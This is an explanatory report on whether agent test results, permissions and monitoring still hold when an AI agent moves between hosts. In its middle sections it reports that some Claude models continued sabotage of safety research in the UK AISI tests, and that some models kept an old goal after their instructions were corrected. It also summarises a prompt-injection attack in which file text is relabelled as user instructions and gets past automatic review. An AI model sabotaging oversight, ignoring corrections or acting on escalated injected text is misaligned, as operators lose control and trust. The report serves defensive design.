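*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary when the same evaluation is repeated. The study ran three models in two harnesses at two sampling settings on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, and repeated each combination ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst scores among the ten repetitions differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Always choosing the most probable token did not remove the variation, because of the rounding differences discussed earlier. With that setting, two runs on one problem produced the same first 93 tokens. The first run then began to "search" for a piece of code, while the second began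 to "check" the source, and only the second solved the problem.

Some differences in the same data are far too large to be chance. Devstral-2, a coding model, solved 63.5% of problems in one harness and 34.9% in the other. DeepSWE-preview's scores were closer, at 31.4% and 34.4%. Ten repetitions are enough to establish that this 3-point gap is real, but one is not. The best result in the lower-scoring harness was 32.4% and the worst in the higher-scoring one was 31.6%, so a tester who ran each once could have ranked them in the wrong order.

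The number of repetitions needed on each host follows from a standard formula. If σ is the standard deviation between repetitions and d the smallest difference worth detecting, then

n ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The median σ in the study was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes 9 repetitions of the whole benchmark on each host, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. For a 5-point difference, 2 are enough.

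Refusals vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters by repeating harmful requests with different random seeds and sampling settings. Depending on the model, the decision to refuse or comply was highly unstable for 7% to 12% of the requests. If the company's agent refuses to pay one altered invoice before the move and pays it afterwards, that alone doesn't show that the move caused the change, though the company should worry about the agent either way.

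Bjarnason and colleagues used harnesses that never shorten the transcript, and they left to future work the variation that summaries introduce. Their figures therefore don't measure how much an agent's results would vary after a weak move that carries a summary.

### What a clean test record is worth

Safety tests often look for events so rare that the testers see none at all. Suppose the company ran its agent 300 times on altered invoices and the agent never paid one. If the true rate of failure is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

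(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so the company would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to bring it down to 0.1%.

A bound of 1% still allows considerable harm, because an agent with a true rate of 1% would have a 63% chance of paying at least one of 100 altered invoices. The calculation also assumes 300 independent draws from the range of invoices the company cares about. If the testers wrote 30 invoices and ran each ten times, they know a lot about those 30 but have sampled the wider range only 30 times. In the worst case, where the agent treats each invoice the same way every time, the bound is 9.5%.

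The bound covers only the tested configuration and the tested range of starting states. Suppose that after some change a fraction q of runs begin in states that the tests never sampled. Without further evidence, the failure rate in those runs could be anything up to 100%, so the overall bound becomes

(1 − q) × 1% + q.

If 5% of runs start from untested states, this is about 6%. If all of them do, the test provides no bound.

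Repeating the 300 runs on the new host gives a bound on the agent's failure rate there, but it is a weak way to compare the two hosts. If the agent never failed on the old host and fails three times on the new one, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the hosts were equally safe, each failure would be about as likely to happen on one as on the other, so all three would happen on the same host about a quarter of the time. With no failures on the old host, it takes six on the new one for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The company should not wait for six before acting, because three fraudulent payments are a reason to stop the agent whether or not the move caused them.

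### Starting in the middle of a task

Most evaluations start with a fresh agent, but an agent that has just made a strong move starts with a transcript full of its earlier decisions. Experiments show that this history can matter a great deal.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated stock-trading job. The agents' instructions told them to maximise profit, but messages during the job pressed them to cut emissions instead. A drift score ranged from 0, if an agent had all its money in stocks that served the assigned goal, to 1, if it had all its money in the others. When started afresh, all the newer models stayed at or near 0 for 30 steps, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not.

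The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after step 30, with its transcript presented as their own history. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had just shown no drift, generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to their instructions.

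*Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, offers an explanation. It replaced an agent's past actions with random strings and found that the agent drifted more when the transcript contained more of them. This suggests that models tend to continue whatever pattern is in their history.

After a move, a model usually continues from its own history, not a weaker model's. Menon and colleagues tested a case closer to this: they let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to minimise emissions and had the same model continue with its transcript. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. An operator who corrects an agent's instructions during a strong move therefore can't assume that the correction will take effect. The experiments were small, with ten runs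 per condition in the trading job, and in a second simulation, a hospital emergency room, the effect of an inherited transcript depended heavily on the setting.

Tests for sabotage, a more alarming behaviour, show the same contrast. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave four Claude models the role of research assistant inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. It found none when the models started fresh. It then placed them in the middle of tasks where earlier actions had already begun to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while a preview version of Opus 4.7 never did. Because the institute chose those histories for their bad behaviour, the percentages don't indicate how often an ordinary moved agent would misbehave. They do show that a model with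 no observed sabotage from fresh starts can still continue sabotage in several per cent of cases when it starts partway through a task.

An agent that had stayed on its old host would have reached the same transcript and had the same tendencies, so the move itself does not cause the problem. Tests that run whole tasks also do pass through intermediate states, so their results can limit the failure rate from those states. Suppose that 300 complete runs have established a failure rate of at most 1% per run. If states like the agent's present one come up in a fraction f of runs, the failure rate from such a state is at most 1%/f. This limit is 2% for a state that occurs in half of all runs and 20% for one that occurs in 5% of runs. For a state that occurs in only 1% of runs, the tests set no limit.

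Moved agents may well be in unusual states, because operators often move an agent when its machine has failed, its task has run longer than planned or something looks wrong. Each of these makes it less likely that the tests covered the agent's situation. The company's tests used only one invoice each, so none of them put the invoice agent in a state close to its present one.

A weak move discards the transcript, along with any drift it would have contributed to. But the new invoice agent would start with a list of five payments, which no test included, so its state would still be untested. If the old agent wrote a summary for the new one, the summary might also present the old agent's mistakes as facts. Discarding the transcript also doesn't undo changes outside it. In one of Menon and colleagues' experiments, several models that had identified the right goal invested new money correctly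 but failed to sell the stocks that the previous agent had bought. A new agent without the transcript would have inherited the same portfolio.

The company can prepare for a weak move more easily than for a strong one. It knows what form the starting data will take, so it can add handover lists of various lengths to its tests in advance, including some with an unresolved payment. A strong move carries over the transcript of a half-finished job, and those transcripts vary far more than handover lists do.

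### Do small changes of host matter?

An operator might object that all this is excessive for an ordinary move, in which the same model and harness go from one rented server to a similar one. Considerable evidence supports this view. Tripling the memory allowance did not detectably change scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and a fivefold increase added only 1.54 points on SWE-bench. Two of Gringras's three harnesses changed average safety by less than a point, and changing the harness is a much bigger change than changing the server. Mild compression barely affected refusals. A company that had to repeat every test before every move would either stop moving agents or stop testing them properly.

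The objection is probably right about average performance on similar machines. It is weaker for rare and serious failures, because a margin that is sensible for an average can hide a large relative change. If the rate of fraudulent payments rose from 0.1% to 2%, the difference would still fit inside Gringras's 2-point margin. But a company that pays 3,000 invoices a year, each carrying that risk, would make 60 fraudulent payments instead of 3. No experiment described here measured a rare safety failure on two otherwise identical hosts, so the claim that small changes are harmless in this respect is plausible but untested.

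A company could retest a particular agent to find out whether its results still apply after a move. It would have to decide beforehand how large a difference it will ignore, because failing to find a difference in a small test proves little. It would then run the same tasks on both hosts over the same days, since Anthropic's engineers had the impression that scores varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers. If scores vary as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found, running a 500-task benchmark about 10 times on each host gives an 80% chance of confirming that the average scores differ by less than 2 points, if the hosts are in fact equal. For rare failures, bounding the failure rate at 1% takes 300 runs without a failure, and bounding it at 0.1% takes 3,000.

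The starting states matter as much as the number of runs. The company can test the exact state from which the agent will resume by repeatedly restoring a checkpoint on the new host and letting each copy finish the job. The copies must deal with a simulated bank, or they would pay real invoices, and the simulation has to include awkward cases, such as a sixth payment that may or may not have gone through. With seven invoices left, 300 continuations would make at most 2,100 simulated payments if the agent pays each invoice once. If none of them failed, that would put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate from that state on that host. Fresh starts could not establish that limit, however many were run. The real agent would have to wait during the tests while the facts in its transcript went out of date, so the company would do better to rehearse with a checkpoint from an earlier working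 day, which would be a close but not exact match.

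## Whether permissions and approvals still hold after a move

After testing its invoice agent on the new host, the company still has to find out what the agent can reach from there. A permission allows an agent to do something to a particular resource. To use the permission, the agent needs a name for the resource, such as "the payments account", and usually a credential that the resource's owner accepts.

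The name and the credential together form a binding, so whether a permission survives should depend mostly on how the operator handles the data space, and much less on whether the move is strong or weak. If the operator handles a binding badly, the agent can lose access it needs, gain access it shouldn't have, or apply a valid permission to the wrong object. Losing access is usually the safest of these failures, because the agent stops and someone notices, but an agent that can no longer reach a list of known fraudsters may make a payment without checking the list.

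The effect of a move also depends on who keeps the record of the permission. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) contrasts two arrangements. A bank can list the agents that may use each account, or an agent can carry a token stating what it may do. If the bank keeps a list, the moved agent has to prove that it is the one listed. A token has to reach the new host, and the bank may also demand proof that the agent presenting it is the intended one.

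### Five kinds of permission

| Permission | Strong move | Weak move | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token that anyone holding it can use | Carries the token if it is in the saved memory or files | Carries the token only if the operator sends it | Excess access if the old host keeps a copy; lost access if the token stays behind |
| Credential tied to a key in the host's hardware | Leaves the key behind | Leaves the key behind | Lost access until the new host has its own credential |
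| Allow-list in the host's settings | New host's list applies | New host's list applies | Lost access, excess access or the wrong object |
| One-time human approval | Carries any record of it in the transcript | Loses that record unless the starting data includes it | Lost access, or excess access if the agent uses it twice |
| Access that comes from where the agent runs | New host's access applies | New host's access applies | Lost access, excess access or the wrong object |

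Strong and weak moves differ only for tokens and approvals, and an operator can remove those differences by sending the token or approval separately.

A bearer token, such as an API key, gives access to anyone who has it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The analysis found that 88% of the servers require credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Such a token works from any machine, so copying it gives the new host access without removing the old host's access. A strong move can also copy a token unintentionally, because it was somewhere in the saved memory. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a migration protocol that avoids this. The checkpoint can refer to a secret without containing it, and a separate "bind" step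 finds the matching credential on the new host.

Credentials tied to hardware don't move with the agent. The private key never leaves a secure chip, so even a perfect copy of the agent's memory doesn't contain it. In Ganesan's design, a separate program holds the keys and signs requests for the agent, within limits that a person has approved in a signed "mandate". When a session moves from a laptop to the cloud, the laptop's key stays on the laptop, and the cloud agent gets a new credential under a "child mandate", which can be narrower than the original but never broader.

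A mandate also sets a minimum level of protection for the keys, and a child mandate can't lower it. An agent whose mandate requires hardware that isolates both its code and its keys therefore could not move from a suitable cloud server to an ordinary laptop, and this loss of access is intentional. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so nobody knows how often such rules would block moves that an operator needs.

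In Anthropic's Claude Code, a saved conversation determines little about an agent's permissions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads its standard settings files at every launch, so the new host's rules apply, including any allow-list of commands the agent can run without asking. Resuming a session doesn't restore access to extra directories the user had added. If the user started the session with a custom agent definition that limits the agent's tools, Claude Code looks for that definition when it resumes. If it can't find the definition, it shows a warning and continues with the default tools. An operator who copies the transcript to a new machine but forgets the definition could therefore end up with a less restricted agent.

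Even on the same machine, the way a user resumes a session can also change its permission mode, which sets what the agent may do without asking. Continuing a named session from the terminal usually restores its earlier mode. Resuming it in a non-interactive run usually gives it the mode a new run would have, and opening it from inside another session usually gives it that session's mode.

An allow-list can also approve the wrong object, because it matches names. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined eight coding agents and found that stored approvals could remain in force after the files or settings behind a command had changed. Folder permissions have the same weakness. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, an agent is allowed to read anything in one project folder, which contains a link called "exports/latest" to payroll files elsewhere.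 The agent can read those files if the permission check looks only at the name, but not if it follows the link first. A move can create this problem without an attacker, since a copied link may lead somewhere else on the new machine.

The manager's approval of the sixth invoice can be used only once. If a separate service stores such approvals, the new agent can look this one up after either kind of move. The service also has to record each use, because a restored agent may try to use an approval again, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues showed. *AID-Guard* (2026) ties each human confirmation to the exact details of one action. A store outside the agent marks the confirmation as used in the same step that issues permission to act, so no general "confirmed" status is left to reuse.

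Ganesan's approvals are similarly narrow. The manager signs a description of one action, and that description includes the agent's credential. An agent with a new credential after a move couldn't use an earlier approval and would have to ask again.

Some of an agent's access depends only on where it runs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the agent can run any command its user could run from the command line. It can therefore reach whatever that user's account can reach on that machine, unless permission rules or a sandbox limit it. If a technician resumes the invoice agent from an administrator's account, the agent may gain access to every system the administrator manages. Neither kind of move transfers the old host's access, because the new host supplies its own.

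### What current standards tie access to

Engineers are adapting existing identity standards to agents. Many of these build on OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account. MCP has OAuth-based authorization rules, but Ganesan notes that they produce bearer tokens by default. Other standards tie access to something more specific:

| Standard | What it ties access to | Effect of a move |
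|---|---|---|
| DPoP | A key that the client holds | A copied token is useless without the key |
| OAuth Token Exchange | A user and the program acting for that user | The new host can request its own token for the same user |
| ID-JAG | The user's login session and the company's access policy | Access can continue, but the grant carries no evidence about the new environment |
| SPIFFE | A running program, or "workload" | The new host issues its own short-lived identity |

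DPoP ties a token to one host only if the key can't leave that host. If the agent's process keeps the key in ordinary memory, a strong move copies the key along with the token, and both hosts can then use the token. A weak move that sends only the transcript and the token leaves the key behind, so the agent loses access on the new host. The two kinds of move differ here only because the operator stored the key in the execution state.

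Proving which program is running doesn't establish what it should be allowed to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that workload identity must be combined with information about the user the agent acts for. Even proof that the agent holds the right key doesn't show that the model chose a tool for an authorized purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a concept paper on agent identity. One of its goals, according to *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), is to manage a program's identity separately from its authorization. That separation would suit agents that move, because a new host could issue a new identity without anyone having to decide again what the agent may do.

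Sometimes, though, someone should review a permission after a move. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines when an old grant remains valid after a change in the agent or its context. Suppose the company set its 10,000 euro daily cap because the agent had passed its tests, and then upgraded the harness during the move. The bank would still accept the credential, but the company would have lost part of its reason for granting access. A stable identity doesn't solve this. *SoulAuth* (2026), which proposes long-lasting identities for AI agents, acknowledges that the same recorded identity before and after a move doesn't establish that the memory, model, policy or behaviour is unchanged.

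### Approvals recorded in the transcript

Approvals written in the transcript seem to contradict the idea that permissions are bindings. If the manager types "yes, pay the sixth invoice" into the conversation, the approval becomes part of the execution state. A strong move carries the approval to the new host, but a weak move may not.

With conventional access control, the text of a transcript cannot grant permission. Anthropic explains that Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules, and that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. A transcript containing the manager's "yes" is evidence of an approval and might lead the agent to attempt the payment, but the rules on the new host would still determine whether the agent could make it.

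In automatic permission review, by contrast, a second model reads the conversation to work out what the user wanted, then decides whether to allow each proposed action. The approval in the transcript can therefore determine whether an action is allowed or blocked. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in this mode by default.

The strong/weak distinction therefore matters for permissions that a reviewing model infers from text. A strong move with the full transcript gives the new reviewer the same evidence. A fresh start removes that evidence, so the reviewer may block a payment the manager has approved. With a summary, the outcome depends on what the summary includes about the approval and how the harness presents it.

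### When a rebuilt context gives text more authority

AI developers train language models to give different weight to text from different sources. A model should follow its system instructions and its user's requests, but treat a web page or an email as information only. The harness labels each message with its source. If a harness changes a label when it rebuilds the conversation, the model can give the text more authority than its author had.

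He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, call this "instruction privilege escalation". They put text on three levels:

tool < user < system

Text from files, web pages and other tool results starts at the lowest level. Escalation occurs when H(c) > P(c), where P(c) is the level at which a piece of text c first reached the agent and H(c) is the level the harness gives it in a rebuilt context. The model then receives the wrong label, so escalation can occur even if the model reads the context correctly.

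In one example, a coding agent read a project file containing a request to start a server. It refused because the server would let outsiders run commands on the machine. When the main agent instead passed the request to a subagent running on the same model, the harness presented it as a message from the user, and the subagent started the server. With automatic review switched on, the reviewer recognised the action as high-risk but allowed it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action", although no user had approved it.

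He and colleagues tried 13 harmful objectives on six coding agents. They first tested three existing attack methods that left the malicious text at the tool level, and none got past automatic review on the three agents that offered it. After escalation to the user level, the attacks achieved all 13 objectives on all six agents without review, and also on the three agents that offered review when it was on. The researchers allowed up to ten attempts per objective, and the average success rate per attempt ranged from 32% to 100%.

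These were deliberate attacks, so the rates don't show how often text gains authority in ordinary use. He and colleagues tested handovers to subagents, long-running goals that the harness keeps repeating to the agent, and scheduled tasks, but not moves between machines. A weak move has the same essential step, though, because the new harness builds a fresh context from material the old agent supplied.

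Suppose the invoice agent had read a supplier's email saying that future payments should go to a different account. In the old transcript, the email was a tool result. If the old agent writes a summary and the new harness supplies it as the user's first message, the change of account can look like an instruction from the company. Even a summary written in good faith can mix what the manager ordered with what a supplier asked for.

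In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) classify this failure as a kind of migration, because the text crosses a boundary of authority even when its wording stays the same. They also describe AuthMem-Bench, which tests the memories that agents write for themselves. It uses pairs of histories with the same claim and the same later task, but the source of the claim permits the intended use in only one history of each pair. The failure occurs when the agent condenses its history into a memory that keeps the claim but not whether its source permitted that use. A handover summary could fail in the same way.

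A strong move avoids the problem if it restores every message with its original label and the new harness interprets the labels as the old one did. Changing the harness can violate these conditions. In the versions that He and colleagues examined, Codex loaded a project's AGENTS.md file at the user level, while Kimi and OpenCode loaded it at the system level. An operator who moved a project from Codex to OpenCode would therefore give the file more authority without editing it.

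Recording the source of each statement in the summary would help, but the new model could still misjudge it. For payments, the company would do better to have the reviewer check approvals against a record the agent cannot write to.

### How Agent libOS treats permissions when it forks a checkpoint

Rechecking permissions whenever an agent resumes would address several of these problems at once. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that does this and manages agents somewhat as an operating system manages programs. An agent needs a "capability", a record of what it may do to a named resource, and usually must also stay within a separate limit for its current task. The runtime checks both when the agent tries to act. A person's approval can't make up for a missing capability.

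A fork creates a new agent from a checkpoint. Agent libOS doesn't simply copy the saved permissions. It compares them with what the source agent is allowed to do now, so that

permissions after the fork ⊆ saved permissions ∩ current permissions ∩ task limit.

It removes revoked and expired grants, removes every grant with a limited number of uses, and narrows the rest to fit the new agent's task. Dropping limited-use grants, even valid ones, keeps the two agents from exceeding the limit together. If the checkpoint contained one unused approval and the fork kept it, the original and the new agent could each use it once.

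If the company forked its invoice agent this way, the new agent could keep lasting permission to read invoices but would lose the one-time approval for the sixth payment. Agent libOS also discards any unfinished actions the model had requested, so the fork wouldn't resend the payment by itself. The company would still have to find out whether the original request had reached the bank.

When an agent resumes in the ordinary way after waiting for a person's approval, the runtime also verifies again that the agent, resource, request details and target state still match. Connections to outside services come from the host's current configuration, not from the checkpoint. This is again a question about bindings, because an agent forked on a different machine would depend on how somebody had set up that machine.

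There is little evidence that narrowing forked permissions works. Zhang ran 33 tasks in which the actions were fixed in advance and no model made choices. With the complete system, none of the 119 effects was unauthorized, and the system wrongly blocked none. Without the narrowing, 1 of 120 effects was unauthorized and one task failed its safety check. This shows that the narrowing can matter, but it is a single case.

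Zhang also did 42 runs with a real model in a single configuration. Twelve were complete workflows, all of them safe, and the other 30 compared two ways of presenting tools to the model. Zhang reports no test in which an agent moved between machines.

Comparing permissions at the moment of a move may not be enough to handle later changes. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (2026), an agent schedules a data export, and the organization then revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export must not go ahead if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may if the agent also has an independent grant from someone else. The agent's permissions before the revocation are the same in both cases, so a new host that receives only a list of them can't tell which case applies. It also needs a record of who granted what, or a connection to a service that keeps one.

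### Permission to move

Since hosts give different access to the agents they run, choosing a host partly means choosing permissions. Let A(h) be the access that host h gives to any agent running on it, and D the set of hosts to which an agent may move itself. Even if the agent carries no credentials, it can eventually use

⋃ A(h) for all h in D.

If the invoice agent has no access to payroll but may move to a server that has it, the agent effectively has access to payroll. Restricting an agent's tools does little to limit its access if it can move to any host it chooses.

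The Agent libOS rules come closest to a policy for both proactive moves, which the agent chooses, and reactive ones, which an operator orders. A change that the agent controls, such as forking or loading a new skill, can't expand the agent's authority over existing resources. The host's software, acting for the operator, can deliberately grant new authority. If these rules were applied to moves, an agent choosing its own destination would keep at most the permissions it already had, even if the new host normally offers more. An operator could add permissions only through an explicit grant.

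Letting agents choose when and where to move can be useful. An agent may be the first to notice that its machine is running out of memory, and waiting for a person to approve a move could interrupt the work at a worse moment. But an attacker can influence the agent's choice by planting instructions in a file it reads. An attacker who could not get the agent to read the payroll this way might still get it to move to a "faster" server that gives agents running on it access to the payroll.

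That risk doesn't arise when an operator orders the move, but the resulting permissions may still be wrong. The technician who moves the invoice agent may have authority over servers but not over payments, so ordering the move should not renew the manager's approval or raise the daily cap. Operators can also expand access by accident, as when the technician resumes the agent from an administrator's account.

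Ganesan's mandates offer a middle course, because the person who signs one decides in advance whether the agent may pass work to another agent with narrower permissions. A company could similarly approve a short list of destinations and let the agent choose among them. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* requires that any change in the agent's capabilities be visible when it migrates. If the company compared those changes before approving each destination, it could exclude the server with payroll access or first remove that access from the agent's account there.

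## Whether monitoring results and logs still hold after a move

A host can check most permissions by looking at a single request, but not the invoice agent's daily cap. Whether the agent may pay 3,000 euros now depends on how much it has already paid today. Something has to store that total between payments, and a new host won't have it unless somebody sends it.

### Monitors as automata

A runtime monitor observes a program's actions and intervenes when the next one would break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, models such a monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states, one or more initial states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each action. Before each action, the monitor looks for a matching transition. If it finds one, it allows the action and changes state; otherwise, it stops the program.

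Schneider's simplest example enforces the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and no transition for sending from the "file read" state. The cap on the invoice agent needs many more states, because the monitor has to store the day's total, T. It starts at T = 0 and handles a payment of a euros as follows:

if T + a ≤ 10,000, allow the payment and set T to T + a; otherwise, block it.

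Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties in the narrow sense, which require that no "bad thing" happens during any run. Whether a run satisfies a safety property depends on that run alone. The payment cap is a safety property, but "the agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is not, because an invoice that is unpaid today may still be paid tomorrow.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as deadlines, because time keeps passing even when the monitor stops the program. Suppose the company requires its agent to respond to every fraud alert within ten minutes. If a move takes fifteen minutes and an alert arrives at the start, the move makes the agent miss the deadline, and no monitor on either host could have prevented it.

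### Why the monitor's state has to move

In Schneider's design, creating a program also creates a monitor in its initial state. This works for a new program, which has no history, but an agent that has just moved does have one. Let u be the events before the move and v the events after it. If δ*(q, w) is the state a monitor reaches from state q after the events w, then

δ*(q₀, uv) = δ*(δ*(q₀, u), v).

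To check v correctly, the new monitor has to start in δ*(q₀, u), the state in which the old monitor finished. If it starts in the initial state q₀, it checks v as if u had never happened. This makes no difference to a rule about single actions, such as a ban on payments above 5,000 euros. A rule that depends on earlier actions can be checked correctly after a move only if the monitor's state reaches the new host or someone can reconstruct it there.

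A strong move doesn't necessarily carry the monitor's state. Schneider requires that the program be unable to write to this state, and the simplest way to ensure that is to keep the state outside the program. In the 1998 model's terms, it then belongs to the host, not to the agent's execution state.

The invoice agent had paid 6,200 euros when the company moved it. If the new counter starts at zero, the agent can pay another 10,000 euros, and the day's total can reach 16,200. The result depends on where the counter was:

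| Move | Location of the counter | Counter after the move | Most the agent can pay that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Old host | 0 | 16,200 euros |
| Strong | Old host | 0 | 16,200 euros |
| Weak | Harness, and not in the starting data | 0 | 16,200 euros |
| Strong | Harness | 6,200 | 10,000 euros |
| Either | Old host, and the operator copies it | 6,200 | 10,000 euros |
| Either | The bank | 6,200 | 10,000 euros |

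These figures assume that the sixth payment never went out. If it did, a reset counter would allow up to 17,600 euros.

The danger is realistic even with only twelve invoices. Suppose the last six total 2,000 euros, and a new agent with no record of any payments pays all twelve, for 9,600 euros. The new monitor would allow every payment, although the company would have spent at least 15,800 euros that day.

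Strong and weak moves affect the counter differently only when it is inside the agent's own software. Schneider describes prototypes called SASI that insert the monitor into the program's code and keep its state in new variables that only the inserted code can use. A strong move carries those variables, while a weak move loses them. But restoring an old checkpoint also restores an old count, so a counter inside the agent can miss the most recent payments.

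An operator who copies the counter separately has to read it after the old agent has stopped. Otherwise the agent could make one more payment that the copy doesn't include.

### State that describes the agent and its files

Other monitors store more than a number. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a monitor for command-line agents that keeps a sensitivity label for each file, another for the information that has entered the agent's context, and the agent's current privilege level. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites it with a confidential server list, and then repeats the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second because overwriting the report changed its label.

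Suppose this agent has also read the list, and an operator then moves the agent and its files to a host with a fresh copy of Tether. The new monitor takes its initial labels from the user's rules, which mark the report as public and the agent's context as free of sensitive data, so it would allow the upload. A strong move is riskier than a weak one in this case, because a new agent with an empty transcript and no copied files would match the fresh labels.

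An operator who has lost the monitor's state can assume the worst case. Schneider's result implies that forbidding additional runs never violates a policy of this kind, so an overly strict monitor is still safe. The company doesn't know whether the sixth payment went out, but it can assume it did and start the new counter at 7,600 euros. That leaves 2,400 euros for the day. The only drawback is that the monitor may block up to 1,400 euros of legitimate payments.

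Not every rule has a worst case that the monitor can safely assume. In another of Schneider's examples, a seller that has taken a customer's payment may do nothing else until it has served that customer. A monitor that has lost its record of who has paid can't determine which customer the seller must serve. The safe choice is to stop the seller's program until someone finds out who has paid.

### Which history belongs to which agent

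Even if the records are available, the new host has to know which of them belong to the arriving agent. Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (1998), faced this question with programs downloaded from the web. Systems at the time typically decided what such a program could do based on where it came from or who had signed it. Edjlali and colleagues proposed also using a record of what the program had already done. Their system, Deeds, could let a program read local files only if it had never opened a network connection, and open a connection only if it had never read a local file. An unknown program could then do useful work without being able to send the user's files away. Basin (2012) notes that Schneider's monitors can enforce such history-based rules.

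Deeds identified a program by a hash of all its downloaded code, apart from standard libraries. It could save the program's history to the host's disk under this hash, so a program that stopped and restarted on the same machine would get its old history back. This was meant to catch violations spread over several runs that each looked acceptable on their own. A successor agent after a weak move creates the same problem, but Deeds kept the history on one host, so another host would have had to obtain it separately.

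Code is also a poor identity for AI agents. If the company upgraded the harness during the move, the hash would change and the agent would appear to have no history. Conversely, an invoice agent and a travel agent running on the same harness could have the same hash and share a history, because they differ only in their prompts.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes another approach with Dogwood, a policy language for agents. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example in which an agent may sell shares only if someone approved that sale within the past hour. Rules can also count events or add up amounts. Each rule covers only events with the same session ID. According to AWS, the caller must supply this ID because the gateway that checks the rules does not generate one.

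The history therefore stays at the gateway, and the moved agent needs only the session ID, a short string, to continue it. A weak move can preserve a spending cap by including that ID in the starting data. If the new harness creates a fresh ID instead, the spending total restarts at zero, even after an otherwise complete strong move. According to InfoQ (2026), policies for handoffs between agents were still on Dogwood's roadmap in August 2026.

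Deeds and Dogwood also differ in how much they store. Edjlali and colleagues avoided full logs because counters, yes-or-no values or lists could summarise the history for every rule they considered. With ten sets of checks active, the overhead on opening a file was below 5%. A summary is easy to move, but it works only for the rule it was designed for. If the new host also limits payments to any one supplier, it cannot apply that limit using only a total of 6,200 euros. It can with a full log, because the new monitor can process the old events and work out its own starting state. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that already checks its rules against the record of the whole run.

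### Log entries, verdicts and present behaviour

A move affects different kinds of monitoring results differently. A log entry, such as a record that the agent paid the fifth invoice at 11:40, describes a past event, so it still holds after the move if the original monitor recorded the event correctly and the entry arrives unaltered.

A verdict such as "the agent stayed within its cap until the move" covers finished work, so it still holds after the move, provided that the log was complete and the verdict is tied to the rule in force at the time.

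But an agent can pass monitoring on each host and still break a rule over the whole day. The agent in the earlier example paid 6,200 euros before the move and 9,600 after it. Each amount is within the cap, but the day's total of 15,800 euros exceeds it. To combine the two verdicts, the company has to know that the second monitor started where the first one stopped.

The claim that the agent is currently behaving well does not survive the move, because the old monitor can't observe what the agent does on the new host. The company needs a working monitor there. At first, an absence of alerts from the new monitor is weak evidence of good behavior, because a disconnected monitor wouldn't send any either. The company could check the connection by having the harness request an above-cap payment to a dummy account and confirming that the monitor blocks it.

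### Continuing a log on another host

If the new monitor rebuilds its state from the old log, the company needs to know that nobody changed the log on the way. A hash chain makes changes detectable. For each entry eᵢ, the host computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where H is a hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash from the previous entry. Anyone who alters the third payment changes h₃ and every hash after it. If the company has a trustworthy copy of the latest hash, it can recompute the chain and find the mismatch.

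To continue the chain after a move, the old host adds a handover entry and signs the result. For the invoice agent, the entry would give the total of 6,200 euros, the unresolved sixth payment and the name of the new host. The new host checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares the sum of the five payments with the stated total. It then includes the last hash in its own first entry, which links the two parts of the log.

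A NIST guide to mobile agent security describes an early version by Karjoth and colleagues for agents that collect results from many hosts. Each host signs its entry and binds it to all the earlier entries and to the identity of the next host. The design also encrypts every entry so that only the agent's owner can read it. That protects price quotes from competitors, but it would prevent a new monitor from adding up the payments. The company would have to make the entries readable to the new host as well.

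Removing entries from the end of the log is harder to detect than altering one in the middle, because the shortened chain is still consistent. If the fifth payment were missing, the new monitor would get too low a total. *A Proposed Security Protocol for Data Gathering Mobile Agents* (Al-Jaljouli, 2004) reports that formal checks had found ways to truncate or alter the data in published protocols. The company can guard against truncation by having each host send its latest hash to a separate server after every payment. The server doesn't need to store the payments.

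A hash chain shows that a record has not changed since it was written, but not that the record was true or complete. For example, a host that never logged a payment can still produce a valid chain.

### Cryptographic traces

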